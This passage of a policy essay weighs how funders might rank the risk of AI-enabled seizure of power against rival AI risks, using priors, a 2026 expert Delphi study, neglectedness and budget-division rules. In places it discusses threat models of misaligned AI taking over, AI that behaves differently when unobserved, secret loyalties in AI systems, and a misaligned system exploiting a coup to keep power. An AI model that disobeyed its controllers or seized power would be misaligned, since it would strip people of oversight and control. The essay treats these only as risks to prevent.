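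The fourth premise follows from the expected-value argument. With a log-uniform prior from 0.001% to 10%, the invented 1-unit safeguard had an expected benefit of about 2.2 units. Nothing in that calculation is specific to seizure. If ministers have the same prior for an engineered pandemic and the loss would be as large, a safeguard that cuts that risk by a fifth is also worth about 2.2 units. The argument supports buying both safeguards but gives no reason to buy either first.

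Some philosophers would dispute the third premise. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. On its account, a probability is a model's prediction, and choosing how to describe a case doesn't by itself determine the prediction. That may resolve the puzzle about which probability is the true one, but a funder comparing two risks still has to choose a model for each.

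Even without a neutral rule for choosing a reference class, some choices can be ruled out by argument. For example, an average over all countries since 1950 gives a 58% chance of a coup within 30 years, and both the critic and their opponents would reject that as a guide to the United States. But seizure still ranks above the other AI risks under some of the remaining classes and below them under others.

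### How far apart two risks could be

Suppose the ministers give seizure and a rival risk the same log-uniform prior, from 0.001% to 10%, and think learning about one would tell them nothing about the other. Let x and y be the base-10 logarithms of the two probabilities. Each logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length 4, and the probabilities differ more than tenfold when x and y are more than 1 apart.

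Every possible pair is a point in a square with sides of 4. The pairs that are more than 1 apart fill two triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 3. Together the triangles have an area of 9, out of 16 for the whole square:

chance of a gap of more than tenfold = (3 ÷ 4)² ≈ 56%

By the same method, there is a 25% chance that the probabilities differ by more than a factor of 100 and a 6% chance of more than a factor of 1,000. But because the two triangles are the same size, there is a 28% chance that seizure is more than ten times as likely as the other risk and a 28% chance that it is less than a tenth as likely. The ministers can be fairly sure that one risk is much more probable than the other, but they can't tell which one.

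If they can afford a safeguard against only one of the risks, picking at random gives an expected benefit of 2.2 units. Knowing which risk was more probable would raise the expected benefit to about 3.9 units, because the larger of the two probabilities averages about 1.9%. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.7 units to find out, which is more than the safeguard costs.

The first premise is a little too strong, however. Someone might rank the risks on grounds other than probability, such as severity. Even ranking them by probability doesn't require confidence about which is more probable. If the rival risk's range ran up to 20% instead of 10%, its mean would be 2.0%, compared with 1.1% for seizure, and a safeguard against it would be worth almost twice as much on average. Yet the chance that the rival risk is more probable than seizure would be only about 53%.

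Ministers who use expected value can therefore rank two risks even if they are only slightly more than 50% confident about which is larger. But the ranking depends on the upper ends of the two ranges, which come from the disputed reference classes. The first premise therefore needs correcting, but the conclusion is mostly unaffected.

### Uncertainty that the risks share

The best reply to the critic is that the two priors are not independent. Much of the doubt about seizure is doubt about whether very capable AI will arrive soon, and the same doubt applies to misaligned takeover. If neither can happen without such AI, the probabilities are:

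P(seizure) = c × s

P(misaligned takeover) = c × m

Here c is the chance that AI surpassing human experts arrives within the period, s is the chance of a seizure if it does, and m is the chance of a misaligned takeover if it does. Dividing the first by the second gives:

P(seizure) ÷ P(misaligned takeover) = s ÷ m

The common factor c cancels when the two risks are compared. Suppose one forecaster gives such AI a 5% chance of arriving within 30 years and another gives it 90%, but both put s at 10% and m at 5%. Their estimates for seizure are 0.5% and 9%, which differ by a factor of 18, but both think seizure is twice as likely as misaligned takeover.

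For example, suppose that c lies between 1% and 100%, and that s and m each lie between 0.1% and 10%, with every factor of ten equally likely. Each risk still ranges from 0.001% to 10%, but the chance that they differ by more than tenfold falls from 56% to 25%, and they can't differ by more than a hundredfold.

Risks can also be ranked when their probability ranges overlap. Suppose s is between 2% and 10%, m is between 0.1% and 1%, and c is again between 1% and 100%. The chance of a seizure then runs from 0.02% to 10%, and the chance of a misaligned takeover from 0.001% to 1%. Although these ranges overlap, seizure is always at least twice as likely, because s is at least twice m and both are multiplied by the same c.

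So the critic is wrong to infer from a wide prior that nobody can rank the risks. The factor c cancels when the two risks are compared, but it still affects whether safeguards are worth funding, since a low enough c would make any costly safeguard a waste of money. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive therefore bears on whether to spend at all, and hardly on which of these two dangers should come first.

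Cancellation still leaves s and m, and reference classes matter for estimating both. For seizure, people still disagree about whether armies will automate, whether leaders will exploit that automation, and whether the record of mature democracies helps predict the result. For misaligned takeover, they disagree about whether training will produce AI with aims of its own and whether anyone would notice in time. If s and m have the same range, shared uncertainty brings the two risks closer together but doesn't show which is larger.

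### Uncertainty that pulls the risks apart

Some shared doubts don't cancel. Whether AI reliably does what its controllers intend affects both risks, but in opposite directions. Let a be the chance that it does. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a human group can seize power only with AI that obeys it, and that AI can take over for itself only if it doesn't obey. If s and m now stand for the chances of each outcome given the right kind of AI, then:

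P(seizure) ÷ P(misaligned takeover) = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (s ÷ m)

The first fraction is 9 if a is 90% and one ninth if a is 10%. Someone who can't say whether a is closer to 10% or 90% is therefore unsure of the ratio by a factor of 81, even before considering s and m. The real relationship is more complicated because a misaligned system might exploit a coup attempt and keep the power for itself, as Finnveden pointed out.

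This makes it hard to rank the risks firmly now, but it also weakens the charge of arbitrariness, because researchers can gather evidence about a. If they kept finding that advanced systems obeyed their controllers even when nobody was watching, a funder would have a good reason to rank seizure higher and misaligned takeover lower. The funder would need to choose a reference class for the starting point, but not for that change.

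Steckler's evidence about offline, guarded weapons also affects the ratio, because isolation and guards hinder a president less than they hinder a rogue AI. Someone persuaded by this evidence should lower both estimates, but should lower the one for misaligned takeover more.

Some other AI risks require a different level of AI capability than seizure does, so the probability of reaching that level doesn't fully cancel when we compare them. A cyberattack or an engineered pandemic may need much less capable AI than a coup does. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. If AI good enough for gradual disempowerment has a 90% chance of arriving and AI good enough for a seizure has a 30% chance, the ratio of seizure risk to disempowerment risk includes a factor of one third. People who disagree about how fast AI will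 improve may therefore disagree about the ranking.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks on the same scale. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the questions covered the following five years.

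For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new AI-specific precautions, and again assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
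|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

With mitigations, the figure for environmental harm was also 12%, and the figure for inequality and unemployment was 11%. Misaligned AI was at 9%, about 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual.

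Power centralization ranks high on every measure, but its exact rank depends on the question. It comes fourth on mean severity, third on the chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and joint fourth on that chance when mitigations are assumed. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to name up to three risks that worried them most, it came second. Weapons and cyberattacks were named by 26.8% and power centralization by 23.5%, a gap of about nine people.

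#### Do the intervals allow a ranking?

The intervals show how much each average might have changed if a different sample of similar experts had answered. The true chance of a catastrophe could lie far outside them if the experts make the same mistake.

Even as a record of expert opinion, the figures are too imprecise to rank the leading risks. Dangerous capabilities was 3.5 points above power centralization. If the two groups of experts are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from power centralization being 4.5 points higher to dangerous capabilities being 11.5 points higher. The comparison with false information is also inconclusive, despite a gap of more than 5 points. Saeri and colleagues give no intervals for the mitigated figures, but the top five are within one percentage point of one another.

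Six of the 24 risks averaged below 10% under business as usual, which is less than the lower end of the interval for power centralization. It is reasonable to conclude that these experts put power centralization in a leading group, but not that they gave it a specific rank.

#### What the experts were rating

The category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and it covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to greater inequality. That would include a few companies becoming enormously rich without anyone seizing a state. In a supplement, Saeri and colleagues give five examples of experts' comments on this risk, none of which describes a coup. The comments mention stock-market concentration, government surveillance, poorer countries falling behind, rising property prices and big companies squeezing out start-ups.

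The scale of harm also fits seizure poorly. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, or something comparable, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An authoritarian takeover that stops short of this is classed as "severe", one level down. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm. A coup in a large economy could therefore count as a catastrophe because of its financial cost, while one in a small country might not. The 18% includes many futures in which no seizure occurs, and it may exclude some seizures.

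Treating $100 billion and authoritarian lock-in as equally bad also makes the risks hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Experts also seem to have read the financial threshold differently. One apparently spread it over the five years and argued that cyberattacks involving AI already do more than $20 billion of damage a year. On this reading a catastrophe is practically certain, yet the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%.

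The categories also overlap. Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group with exclusive access to AI could use it to seize power through propaganda, political strategy, loopholes in constitutional safeguards and hacked military robots. An expert thinking of such a coup could have counted it under power centralization, under weapons and cyberattacks, or under dangerous capabilities, whose definition includes political strategy. If many chose one of the last two, the figure for power centralization understates their concern about seizure.

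#### Who gave the ratings

Except in the question about top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The 80 people who rated power centralization and the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks were therefore different but overlapping groups. People who choose to study a danger often worry about it more than others do. If this inflates every figure by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, but nobody has shown that the factor is the same for each risk.

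Shared uncertainty is also less likely to cancel out when different groups rate different risks. Suppose cyber specialists think very capable AI has an 80% chance of arriving in time, while specialists in power centralization think it has a 40% chance. Both groups believe their own risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does arrive. The survey would report 16% for cyberattacks and 8% for power centralization, entirely because the groups disagree about AI progress. Comparing the answers of experts who rated both risks would avoid this. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could try it.

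Saeri and colleagues describe other limits of the panel. Its members are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Some volunteered through a public form. About 79% came from North America or Europe, which matters because the risk may look different from a country that has to rent its AI from abroad. Only 4% worked at leading AI companies and 5% in government, where people are likely to know most about who controls the systems.

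The five-year horizon probably lowers seizure's rank. Automating an army may take a decade, so much of the danger could come after 2030. Harms that are already common, such as cybercrime, have no such delay. A ranking that is correct for 2025 to 2030 could therefore be wrong for the next 30 years.

The study is better evidence for taking power concentration seriously than for ranking seizure above other risks. A funder who had never considered the risk should notice that 80 people with relevant knowledge put the chance of catastrophe at 18% on average. But a funder who already has it on a shortlist of five risks will learn almost nothing from the study about how to rank them.

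### Do the other risks have firmer estimates?

The other AI risks also lack an agreed reference class, so a funder who set seizure aside for that reason could not turn to them for more reliable numbers. The critic's objection would be stronger if seizure were unusual in this respect.

Freitas-Groff's probability estimates for human extinction by AI spanned a factor of about 1,700, depending on how he combined his reference classes. An estimate for engineered pandemics could start from natural pandemics, which have killed tens of millions of people, or from past attacks with biological agents, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. Neither class includes an attacker helped by advanced AI.

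*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing catastrophic AI risks such as biological weapons designed with AI's help, uses a simple insurance model that calculates expected loss by multiplying the average number of disasters by the average loss from each. If each of those is uncertain by a factor of 100, their product can vary by a factor of 10,000. Estimates for a pandemic can therefore range as widely as those for a coup, even when neither factor seems hopelessly uncertain on its own.

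There is no agreed estimate of the probability of gradual disempowerment either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two prominent accounts of it and observes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Someone who doubts that assumption has to lower their estimate, but no historical record indicates by how much.

This difficulty applies to catastrophic AI risks generally. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop about the technical basis of risk models, reports that most work on these risks is still qualitative, and that people dispute the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key quantities. This makes the work hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize.

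A funder who moves money from seizure to misaligned takeover because the estimates for seizure are unreliable is also ranking the two risks, with no better support. If uncertain reference classes made it arbitrary to favour seizure, they would make neglecting it equally arbitrary.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because they happen constantly and analysts can estimate what they cost. A funder might reasonably prefer to work on a danger with a track record because it is better understood. But that record covers ordinary cybercrime and is much weaker evidence about a catastrophic attack by AI that surpasses human experts. A funder worried about such an attack has to extrapolate, as with coups.

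This reply shows that the critic has no more reason to put seizure last than others have to put it first, but not that seizure should be first. A defender of that ranking who relies on this reply has conceded that the ranking is arbitrary.

### Choosing without a ranking

People often make reasonable choices that the evidence doesn't require, so the critic is also wrong to assume that such choices are arbitrary. A young doctor who can't rank cancer research against malaria research may choose malaria, spend 30 years on it and do a great deal of good. Another doctor with the same information could choose cancer research, and neither would have made a mistake.

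Under the permissive rules for imprecise probabilities, funders can be in the same position. Suppose a funder has 1 unit to spend and can buy a safeguard against either seizure or an engineered pandemic. Each risk has a probability between 0.001% and 10%, with no weights on the values in that range, and each safeguard is worth 200 units times the probability of the risk it addresses. If the chance of seizure is 5% and the chance of a pandemic is 0.5%, the safeguard against seizure is worth 10 units and the other is worth 1. If the probabilities are reversed, the values are reversed too. Neither safeguard is better under every combination of probabilities in the range, so the funder may choose either.

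This freedom has limits. It doesn't cover an option that is worse than another at every probability, such as paying 3 units for protection that is available for 1. It also doesn't extend to every imaginable danger. If the highest defensible probability of some risk is 0.0001%, and the harm and the effect of a safeguard are the same as for seizure, that risk should rank below seizure at every point in the range. The funder also has reason to stick with a choice. Someone who funds audits one year, pandemic detection the next and then audits again may pay twice to train people and finish neither project.

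A permissible choice to prioritise seizure isn't evidence that seizure is a greater risk than the others. A private funder can honestly say that seizure is one of several serious AI risks and that it decided to work on this one, and the critic has no good complaint against that. An organisation that publishes a ranked list for other people to follow needs a stronger justification. 80,000 Hours puts power concentration second, after misaligned takeover, and its ranking is meant to influence readers who might otherwise have chosen pandemics. It has to defend that order with reasons those readers could share, and the probabilities alone don't provide those reasons.

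## Can severity, neglectedness or a divided budget settle the matter?

Funders who can't show that a seizure of power is more likely than other AI risks may still have reasons to put it first. It might do more harm if it happened, or so few people might be working on it that an extra dollar would do more good there. Funders could also divide their money among the risks instead of ranking them.

### Where the probability enters

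80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, which others call tractability. Scale is the expected harm, neglectedness is how little people already spend on the problem, and tractability is how much of it more spending would solve. Together they give the value of an extra dollar:

benefit per extra dollar = p × H × t ÷ R

Here p is the probability of the disaster, H is the harm it would do, and R is what people already spend on preventing it. A 1% increase in spending removes t% of the risk. If p is 1%, H is $100 billion, t is 0.1 and R is $4 million, an extra dollar is worth $25. If R were $100 million instead, an extra dollar would be worth $1.

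The disputed probability, p, is part of the scale, p × H, so it still matters however neglected the problem is. The probability can also affect tractability, t. 80,000 Hours warns that the forces concentrating power, such as the automation of work and a runaway lead for one AI developer, may be too strong to change. If so, money achieves least in the futures where seizure is most likely. Raising p from 1% to 10% while lowering t from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the value of an extra dollar unchanged at $25.

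### Would human takeover be worse than AI takeover?

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He starts by comparing average people with average AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from both. Developers reward AI models for being honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

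But a person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson considers less likely in AI. An AI that seized power would also be atypical, because its training must have failed in some way. What future AI will value is also more uncertain than what people value.

A made-up example shows why that uncertainty matters. Values are scored so that higher is better, and the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI systems have better values on average.

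Davidson doubts that a cut-off like this is realistic. He thinks whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control. Training might fail to teach it to accept control but still give it decent values. If accepting control and having decent values were unrelated, the AI systems that took over would have the same average score as the rest, which is 1. He leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

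The case for the opposite view is that most people want happiness, love and friendship, so a future under a human ruler would probably contain some of what people value, while an AI might want something no human would value at all. Davidson concedes that companies may train future AI mainly on automated tasks, such as programming, which reward productivity more than kindness. AI trained this way might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects it would create a good deal of value.

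80,000 Hours also gives reasons why extremely concentrated power might be tolerable. AI could produce enough wealth for everyone to live well, if the rulers allowed it, and completely secure rulers would have less reason to silence or torture opponents. It doesn't find these reasons very convincing. It cites the Khmer Rouge, which murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as one example of what a small group can do with unchecked power.

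### Is the disagreement about severity as wide?

Davidson doesn't say how many times worse than misaligned takeover human takeover might be. He once assumed, for the sake of argument, that it was a tenth as bad. If it is somewhere between a tenth as bad and twice as bad, its severity is uncertain by a factor of 20, while reasonable estimates of the probability of seizure differ by a factor of more than 100.

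The severity range is this narrow only if both takeovers would be global and permanent. The number of people affected and the duration are then the same for both, so they cancel out. They don't cancel when a funder compares seizure with a cyberattack, or decides how much to spend on preventing seizure. A dictator who ruled 100 million people for 30 years would affect 3 billion person-years. A regime that ruled 8 billion people for 1,000 years would affect 8 trillion, about 2,700 times as many. People can therefore disagree as widely about severity as about probability.

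80,000 Hours thinks a regime that seized power with AI could last because people without jobs can't strike, uprisings would fail against an automated army, and a single global government would have no foreign enemies. The last reason doesn't apply to a dictator who controls only one country. Multiplying the chance of a coup in one country by the harm of permanent world rule overstates the expected harm, because most coups would not lead to world rule.

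Someone who expects a seizure of power to produce a lasting global regime could still rank it above cyberattacks on severity. Severity is much less useful for ranking seizure against takeover by misaligned AI, because people disagree about which would be worse.

### How neglected is it?

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration driven by AI, and fewer working on it full time. The only public grant round it knew of was a $4 million programme, although more money was available privately.

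That description fits the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million and has funded 13 projects. Only part of the money went towards preventing a seizure of power, because the projects include journalism about AI companies' political influence, a system for paying publishers when AI uses their data, and guidance on antitrust decisions.

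More money has become available since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, invited work in twelve areas, including secret loyalties and the misuse of autonomous weapons. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year but gave no total. Three grants at the top of that range would cost more in one year than the whole $4 million programme. Longview still says too few people work directly on the problem.

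Related causes receive far more. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 to projects on several catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. Ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on how AI affects society, according to Almeida (2026). That averages $100 million a year. The comparison is imprecise because some of this money may also help to prevent a seizure, and neither figure isolates spending on misaligned takeover.

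How broadly a funder defines the problem matters even more. 80,000 Hours points out that many people in governments, courts and universities work against concentrated power in general. A judge who would rule against an illegal order helps to prevent a coup, even if she has never heard of secret loyalties in AI systems. If a funder counts the courts, spending runs into billions of dollars and the problem no longer looks neglected, but it looks extremely neglected if the funder counts only work on automated armies and secret loyalties. The narrower count is better for judging a grant to develop audits, because courts don't develop them.

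### Can neglect outweigh a ten-thousandfold range?

Suppose people spend $4 million a year on preventing seizure and $100 million on a rival risk with a probability of 3%. The two would do equal harm and are equally tractable. An extra dollar then does more good against seizure if:

p ÷ 4 > 3% ÷ 100

This holds when p is above 0.12%. If spending on the two risks were equal, p would have to be above 3%.

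The ministers' log-uniform range from 0.001% to 10% has a mean of 1.1%. A funder who uses expected value should therefore give the next dollar to preventing seizure, but would have chosen the rival if spending on the two had been equal. Neglect can reverse a ranking even when probabilities are very uncertain, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty, since about half of the ministers' credence lies below 0.12%. For preventing seizure to come first at every probability in the range, people would have to spend more than 3,000 times as much on the rival as on preventing seizure.

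This calculation shows where the next dollar should go, not which risk is greater or deserves more money in total. The answer can also change quickly. If spending on preventing seizure rose to $40 million, p would have to exceed 1.2% for the next dollar to go there, and its mean is 1.1%.

Neglect is a reason to spend more on safeguards only if returns diminish. If a ministry pays inspectors to check military robots one at a time, the thousandth check may be as useful as the first, in which case the number already paid for makes no difference. Early spending also has to achieve something. If a detection method needed a $1 billion laboratory before it could work, the second million dollars would do almost nothing. And if no safeguard can reduce the risk, t is zero and neglect gives no reason to spend anything.

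80,000 Hours says so few people have tried to solve this problem that it is hard to tell how tractable it is. It finds it encouraging that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, but expects opposition from those who would gain.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows even roughly how much it would cost to develop a reliable test for secret loyalties. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the returns on such work in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In his model, a problem has a difficulty D, and people solve it once they have spent D and not before. If they don't know the order of magnitude of D, they can give every factor of ten between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y the same weight. The chance of success by the time they have spent z is then:

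ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

If the test could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling adds about 7.5 points, whether spending rises from $4 million to $8 million or from $400 million to $800 million. Before the work starts, the expected gain is therefore far larger from the fifth million dollars than from the hundredth.

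The logarithmic-returns model assumes the problem is solvable, so someone who gives that a 50% chance should halve the estimated value of the work. The model also fails when people know more about the cost than it assumes. If part of the job is repetitive and sure to cost $1 billion, the first $999 million can't finish that part.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. A field contains many problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others. If the hard problems are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones, and people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of total spending produces about the same benefit. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) finds support for this pattern in several sources, including data on drug approvals and past research progress.

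Returns are only approximately logarithmic. If they were exactly so, an extra dollar would do half as much good after $2,000 had been spent as after $1,000. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, with 100 problems and people working on all of them at once, the value of extra spending fell by a factor of only 1.4 over that interval. He also warns that the approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning of a field. Work on AI-enabled seizure of power is at that stage now, so the argument from neglectedness relies on the approximation where it may be inaccurate.

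### Dividing a budget in proportion to the stakes

With logarithmic returns, a large funder should usually divide its money. Let s₁ and s₂ be the expected harm from two risks, and R₁ and R₂ the amounts spent on them. If both problems are equally uncertain in difficulty and nobody else is spending on them, the funder should maximise:

s₁ × ln(R₁) + s₂ × ln(R₂)

An extra dollar adds s₁ ÷ R₁ if it goes to the first risk and s₂ ÷ R₂ if it goes to the second. Whenever these differ, the funder can do better by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher. The best division makes them equal, which gives:

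R₁ ÷ R₂ = s₁ ÷ s₂

Spending should therefore be proportional to the expected stakes. If seizure has a mean probability of 1.1%, the rival has 3%, and the harms are equal, seizure should get 27% of the budget. Cotton-Barratt similarly conjectures that people who know how valuable each problem is, but not how difficult, should work on all of them at once and divide resources in proportion to the benefits.

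With constant returns, the funder maximises s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ instead. Every dollar then does more good against the risk with the larger stakes, so that risk should get the whole budget even if its stakes are only 1% larger.

The disputed probability is less decisive when the budget is divided, but it still affects how the money is split. Safeguards against seizure would get 0.03% of the budget if the chance of seizure were known to be 0.001%, and 77% if it were known to be 10%.

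### Dividing a budget without probabilities

A funder that won't assign weights to the probabilities can still have a reason to divide its money. The economist Charles Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case all live or all die, or it can give each treatment to half the population and save exactly half. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy.

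Minimax regret, the rule of making the largest possible shortfall as small as possible, favours dividing the population, and the same reasoning applies to a budget. Suppose returns are constant, and each unit spent on safeguards against seizure is worth between 0.002 and 20 units, as it was for the ministers' safeguard. Each unit spent on a rival risk has the same range of value. A funder gives a share d of its budget to seizure safeguards. If that spending turns out to be worth 20 per unit and spending on the rival almost nothing, the regret is about 20 × (1 − d) per unit of budget. If the reverse is true, it is about 20 × d. The larger of these is smallest when d is one half, which limits the regret to about 10 per unit of budget, compared with about 20 if the funder spends everything on one risk.

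*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) gives the general formula. The share for option B is M(B) ÷ [M(A) + M(B)], where M(B) is the most by which B could turn out better than A, and M(A) is the reverse. If the rival's probability is known to be 3%, spending on it is worth 6 per unit. Spending on seizure safeguards could then be better by up to 14 or worse by up to about 6, so those safeguards get 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, of the budget.

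| Rule | Seizure's share if both risks have the same range | Seizure's share if the rival is known to be 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, constant returns | Any share | 0% |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 50% | 27% |
| Minimax regret, constant returns | 50% | 70% |

The last column gives a funder reason to be cautious about minimax regret. Seizure gets most of the money, although its mean probability is about a third of the rival's, because the allocation depends only on the extremes of its probability range. If the top of that range fell from 10% to 4%, seizure's share of the budget would fall from 70% to 25%.

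*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a forum post that applies this kind of reasoning to charitable causes, acknowledges that such upper limits have to be "pulled out of a hat". It also defends dividing money on the ground that a funder may be risk-averse. A commenter objected by imagining a funder who must choose between a 60% chance of helping two people and the certainty of helping one of them, chosen by a coin toss. Both people would prefer the first option, which gives each a 60% chance of being helped instead of 50%, but a sufficiently risk-averse funder would choose the second.

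Dividing money can also help a funder learn. Manski describes a school district that doesn't know whether a summer programme helps students stay in high school. The district begins by enrolling 32.5% of them and raises the share each year as results arrive, reaching 100% after four years. Audit research could work this way, because its results arrive within months. Protection against a coup is harder to divide, because a check that covers half of an army's robots may not give half the protection if the unchecked half is enough to take the capital.

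### Worldview diversification

Some large funders already divide their money among causes, partly because they can't settle which is best. In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes how it does this. It defines a worldview as a set of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its four worldviews each emphasise a different goal: measurable improvements in health and income, prevention of global catastrophes, scientific progress, and animal welfare.

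Coefficient Giving divides its budget among worldviews mainly because people with the same evidence can disagree about values, and there may be no common scale for comparing a healthier life now with a safer distant future. It also argues that each worldview offers a limited number of excellent grants, so a funder that put everything into one would end up funding weaker projects. It accepts that a funder who knew one worldview was far better should put everything behind it, and that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. It has no precise formula for dividing the money.

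This approach doesn't tell a funder how to choose between seizure and misaligned takeover, because both belong under global catastrophes. People who rank these two risks differently mostly disagree about facts, such as whether armies will automate and whether AI will obey its controllers. Values matter more for judging severity, such as how bad it would be to live comfortably under a permanent dictator. The argument about limited opportunities does apply, since a funder could run out of good grants against one risk while good ones against the other went unfunded.

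### What counts as one risk?

An equal split depends on how many worldviews share the money. Open Philanthropy used to name three main worldviews, one of which gave great weight to the long-term future. Coefficient Giving now names four. Under an equal split, that change would have cut each share from a third to a quarter without any new evidence about the causes. Coefficient Giving avoids this problem because it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. But someone still has to decide whether two similar sets of beliefs count as one worldview or two.

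Bargaining between the sides doesn't remove the arbitrariness. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues that if each side has its own budget and negotiates with the others, the resulting trade-offs will depend partly on who is the better or more stubborn negotiator.

The same problem arises with AI risks. Minimax regret gave seizure half of the budget when there was one rival with the same range. Suppose the funder lists seizure by a company and seizure by a head of government separately, and each safeguard works against only one of them. If all three risks keep the same range, each gets a third of the budget, so seizure gets two thirds in total. Perhaps the funder should halve the top of the range for each kind of seizure, since the two together make up the original risk. Each kind then gets 20% and the rival gets 60%, so seizure gets 40% in total rather than the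 original half.

Dividing money in proportion to expected stakes avoids this problem. If seizure has expected stakes of 11 units and the rival 30, seizure gets 27% of the money. Splitting the 11 into 4 for companies and 7 for governments leaves the total at 27%. But this method needs probabilities, which the funder was trying to do without.

Grouping can also distort the comparison of scale and neglectedness. Someone who takes the expected harm from a broad category, such as "power centralization", which in the Delphi study included growing inequality, but takes the spending from a narrow one, such as work on secret loyalties, will exaggerate the value of an extra dollar, because the harm covers more problems than the spending does. To avoid this, the funder can start with a particular grant, such as one for better audits, and ask how much it would reduce each risk and who else would pay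 for it. If the audits would help against both seizure and misaligned takeover, the funder can count both benefits, whichever category the grant is listed under.
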